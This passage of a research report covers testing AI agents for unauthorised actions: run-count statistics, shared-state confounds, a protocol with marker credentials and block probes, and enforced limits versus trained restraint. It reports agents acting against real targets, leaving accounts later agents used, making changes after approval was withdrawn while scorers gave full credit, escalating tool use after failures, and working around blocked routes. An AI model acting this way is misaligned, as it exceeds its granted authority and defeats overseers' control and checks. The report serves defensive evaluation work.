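In AISI's cyber tests, agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, a test of 20 runs would miss the behaviour about 18% of the time, and a test of 35 runs about 5%. But 8.2% is an average over seven models, and the chance of missing the behaviour varies widely between them.

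| Rate of the behaviour | Missed by 20 runs | Missed by 35 runs | Runs for a 5% chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (Mythos 5) | 1% | Under 0.1% | About 13 |
| 8.2% (all models) | 18% | 5% | About 35 |
| 2.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 56% | 36% | About 103 |
| 1% | 82% | 70% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 97% | About 3,000 |

For rare behaviour, the number of runs needed (last column) is roughly 3/*p*. If the rates for two pairings of agent and model differ 11.9-fold, as in *SNARE*, the number of runs they need differs by about the same factor.

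The formula also works backwards. After *n* runs without the behaviour, the highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Siu and colleagues tested ten models with a document that contained a forged statement about who wrote it or what rights the user had. Six of the models never followed either forgery in 15 runs of each, but 15 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18.1%. Boundary-Bench runs each task three times, and three runs without a failure would be compatible with a rate of up to 63%.

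### Runs that affect one another

The formula multiplies the chances of separate runs, which is correct only if the runs don't influence each other and share no hidden condition. OpenAI's agents shared a package service, and AISI's agents left accounts on GitHub that later agents used.

Suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way to leave a working account online, and that half of all later agents use the account once it exists. If the first discovery comes in run 103, about ten of the 122 runs will show the behaviour, close to AISI's total. A tester who takes 8.2% as the rate would calculate an 18% chance of not seeing the behaviour in 20 runs. But if the tester removes the account before starting again, that chance is 82%, because each run has only a 1% chance of showing the behaviour until an agent leaves a new account.

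A condition shared by every run in a batch can mislead testers in the same way. Suppose one in ten batches of runs has a service that agents can write to, and 82% of the agents in those batches misuse it. The average rate is again 8.2%, but a tester who runs a single batch of 20 will see no misuse 90% of the time, because the batch will lack the service. The tester needs to run more batches with different set-ups rather than add runs to the same batch.

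Isolated runs measure how often an agent starts something on its own. To isolate them, the tester has to restore the project between runs, as *Aletheia* does, and also clear every shared service and outside account. If agents will share a service in real use, the tester should also run a group of them together without clearing it. The group then counts as one observation regardless of its size, so OpenAI's board of about 1,200 agents was a single case.

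### A protocol for transitive access

The methods from these studies can be combined into one test. The example here is the coding agent that can message a deployment agent and whose tests can read a publishing token.

1. **Fix the outcomes.** Before the first run, write down each result and the evidence for it, such as "a package appears in the test registry" or "the test copy of the production page changes".
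2. **List the routes.** Start from the graph of grants, including the services that agents share. Add any scripts that call outside services. In an example on slides from UT Austin, a program calls the API of Canvas, a course website, and no permission rule applies.
3. **Plant marker credentials.** Put realistic tokens where real ones might be. Each should open nothing except a test service that records its use, and each location and run should have its own. If the test runner's marker arrives at the service, the tester knows where the agent got it.
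4. **Block the direct route and check the block.** Davidovich and colleagues use three kinds of probe before each run. One confirms that the forbidden operation fails, another tries to get around the block, and another confirms that permitted operations still work. If a probe fails, they discard the attempt.
5. **Measure effects outside the agent's own log.** Read the registry, the service's records and the changed files.
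6. **Repeat after every new connection.** Any event that calls for a new count of the agent's reach, such as a new token or a saved approval, also calls for a new test.

Between the fourth and fifth steps, the tester should first try each route with a script, where one success is enough to show that the route works. The tester should then run agents many times, including on some tasks they cannot finish by permitted means, because failures led agents to use stronger tools in ToolPrivBench.

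The tester can then distinguish the possible reasons for a clean result:

| Marker used at the service | Blocked attempt recorded | Script got through | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | The agent reached the outcome |
| No | Yes | No | The limit held against that attempt |
| No | No | Yes | The route is open, but the agent did not use it |
| No | No | No | The tester found no working route |

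A clean result of the third kind still adds to the count of what the agent can reach.

The fifth step matters because ordinary success scores can hide a violation. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval for a change during three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Four models made the change anyway in every run, and the official scorer gave them full credit because it compares only the final database. Qu and colleagues record commands with both a program placed in front of the shell's commands and the agent's own event stream.

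The records must also be out of the agent's reach. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, advises testers to ask, about everything a scoring program reads, "what if the agent controlled this?" It also recommends setting permissions separately for each task and allowing access only to the internet hosts the task needs.

### What judgement can add to enforced limits

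Some decisions are hard to put in a permission list. Every tool in ToolPrivBench was permitted, so a check against the list would have allowed all the over-privileged choices. In SudoBench's memo example, whether sending the file is right may depend on whose text prompted it, and a list of the user's rights does not include that information. People who favour training models to exercise restraint can fairly argue that such training covers cases nobody wrote down.

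Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do this. They scored each action on six kinds of authority, such as writing, reaching outside the environment and reading secrets. The training penalized whatever exceeded the task's needs:

excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0), for each kind

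On 500 new tasks, the share of runs in which the model succeeded but used too much authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The share in which it succeeded without using too much rose from 64% to 98%, so the model became safer while completing more tasks.

The improvement did not carry over to ToolPrivBench under its normal prompt, where the rate of over-privileged choices was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1%. The main results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 98%, while the other two each reached about 86%. Tu and Tu conclude that such training should complement permission checks and sandboxes rather than replace them.

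Enforced limits have done much better in tests. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to set the permitted actions before the agent reads any outside text, as CaMeL does. That text can then supply details, such as a recipient's address, but cannot add an action. After each action, the system compares the actual result with what it authorized. None of the 949 attacks in one benchmark or the 400 in another succeeded.

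Like DelegateGuard's 45 blocked attacks, these zeros mainly confirm that the system enforces its own rules. TraceGrant's guarantee depends on the details it accepts from permitted sources being genuine, so a false address in a trusted workspace could still redirect a report.

Limits also have drawbacks. Under attack, agents with TraceGrant completed 77% and 83% of their tasks in the two benchmarks. Surapani and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. They would count wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every forbidden call would raise the share of pairs passed only from 49% to 63%, because the models still failed to carry out many permitted requests.

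The case for enforced limits is stronger when the aim is to count what an agent can reach. Removing one statement from a prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from zero to 17.1%, and a few failed tool calls changed what GPT-5.2 chose, although neither affected what the agents had access to. These results support the cautious way of drawing the graph, which counts a restriction only if code outside the model enforces it. Researchers can then use tests of judgement to estimate how often agents will take the routes that remain open.

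Blocking one route can also lead agents to use others, as the workarounds in Boundary-Bench show, so each new limit is a reason to test again. Instructions that name a permitted alternative can make this less likely. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, agents that could not publish to production could use staging instead, and nearly all of them did.
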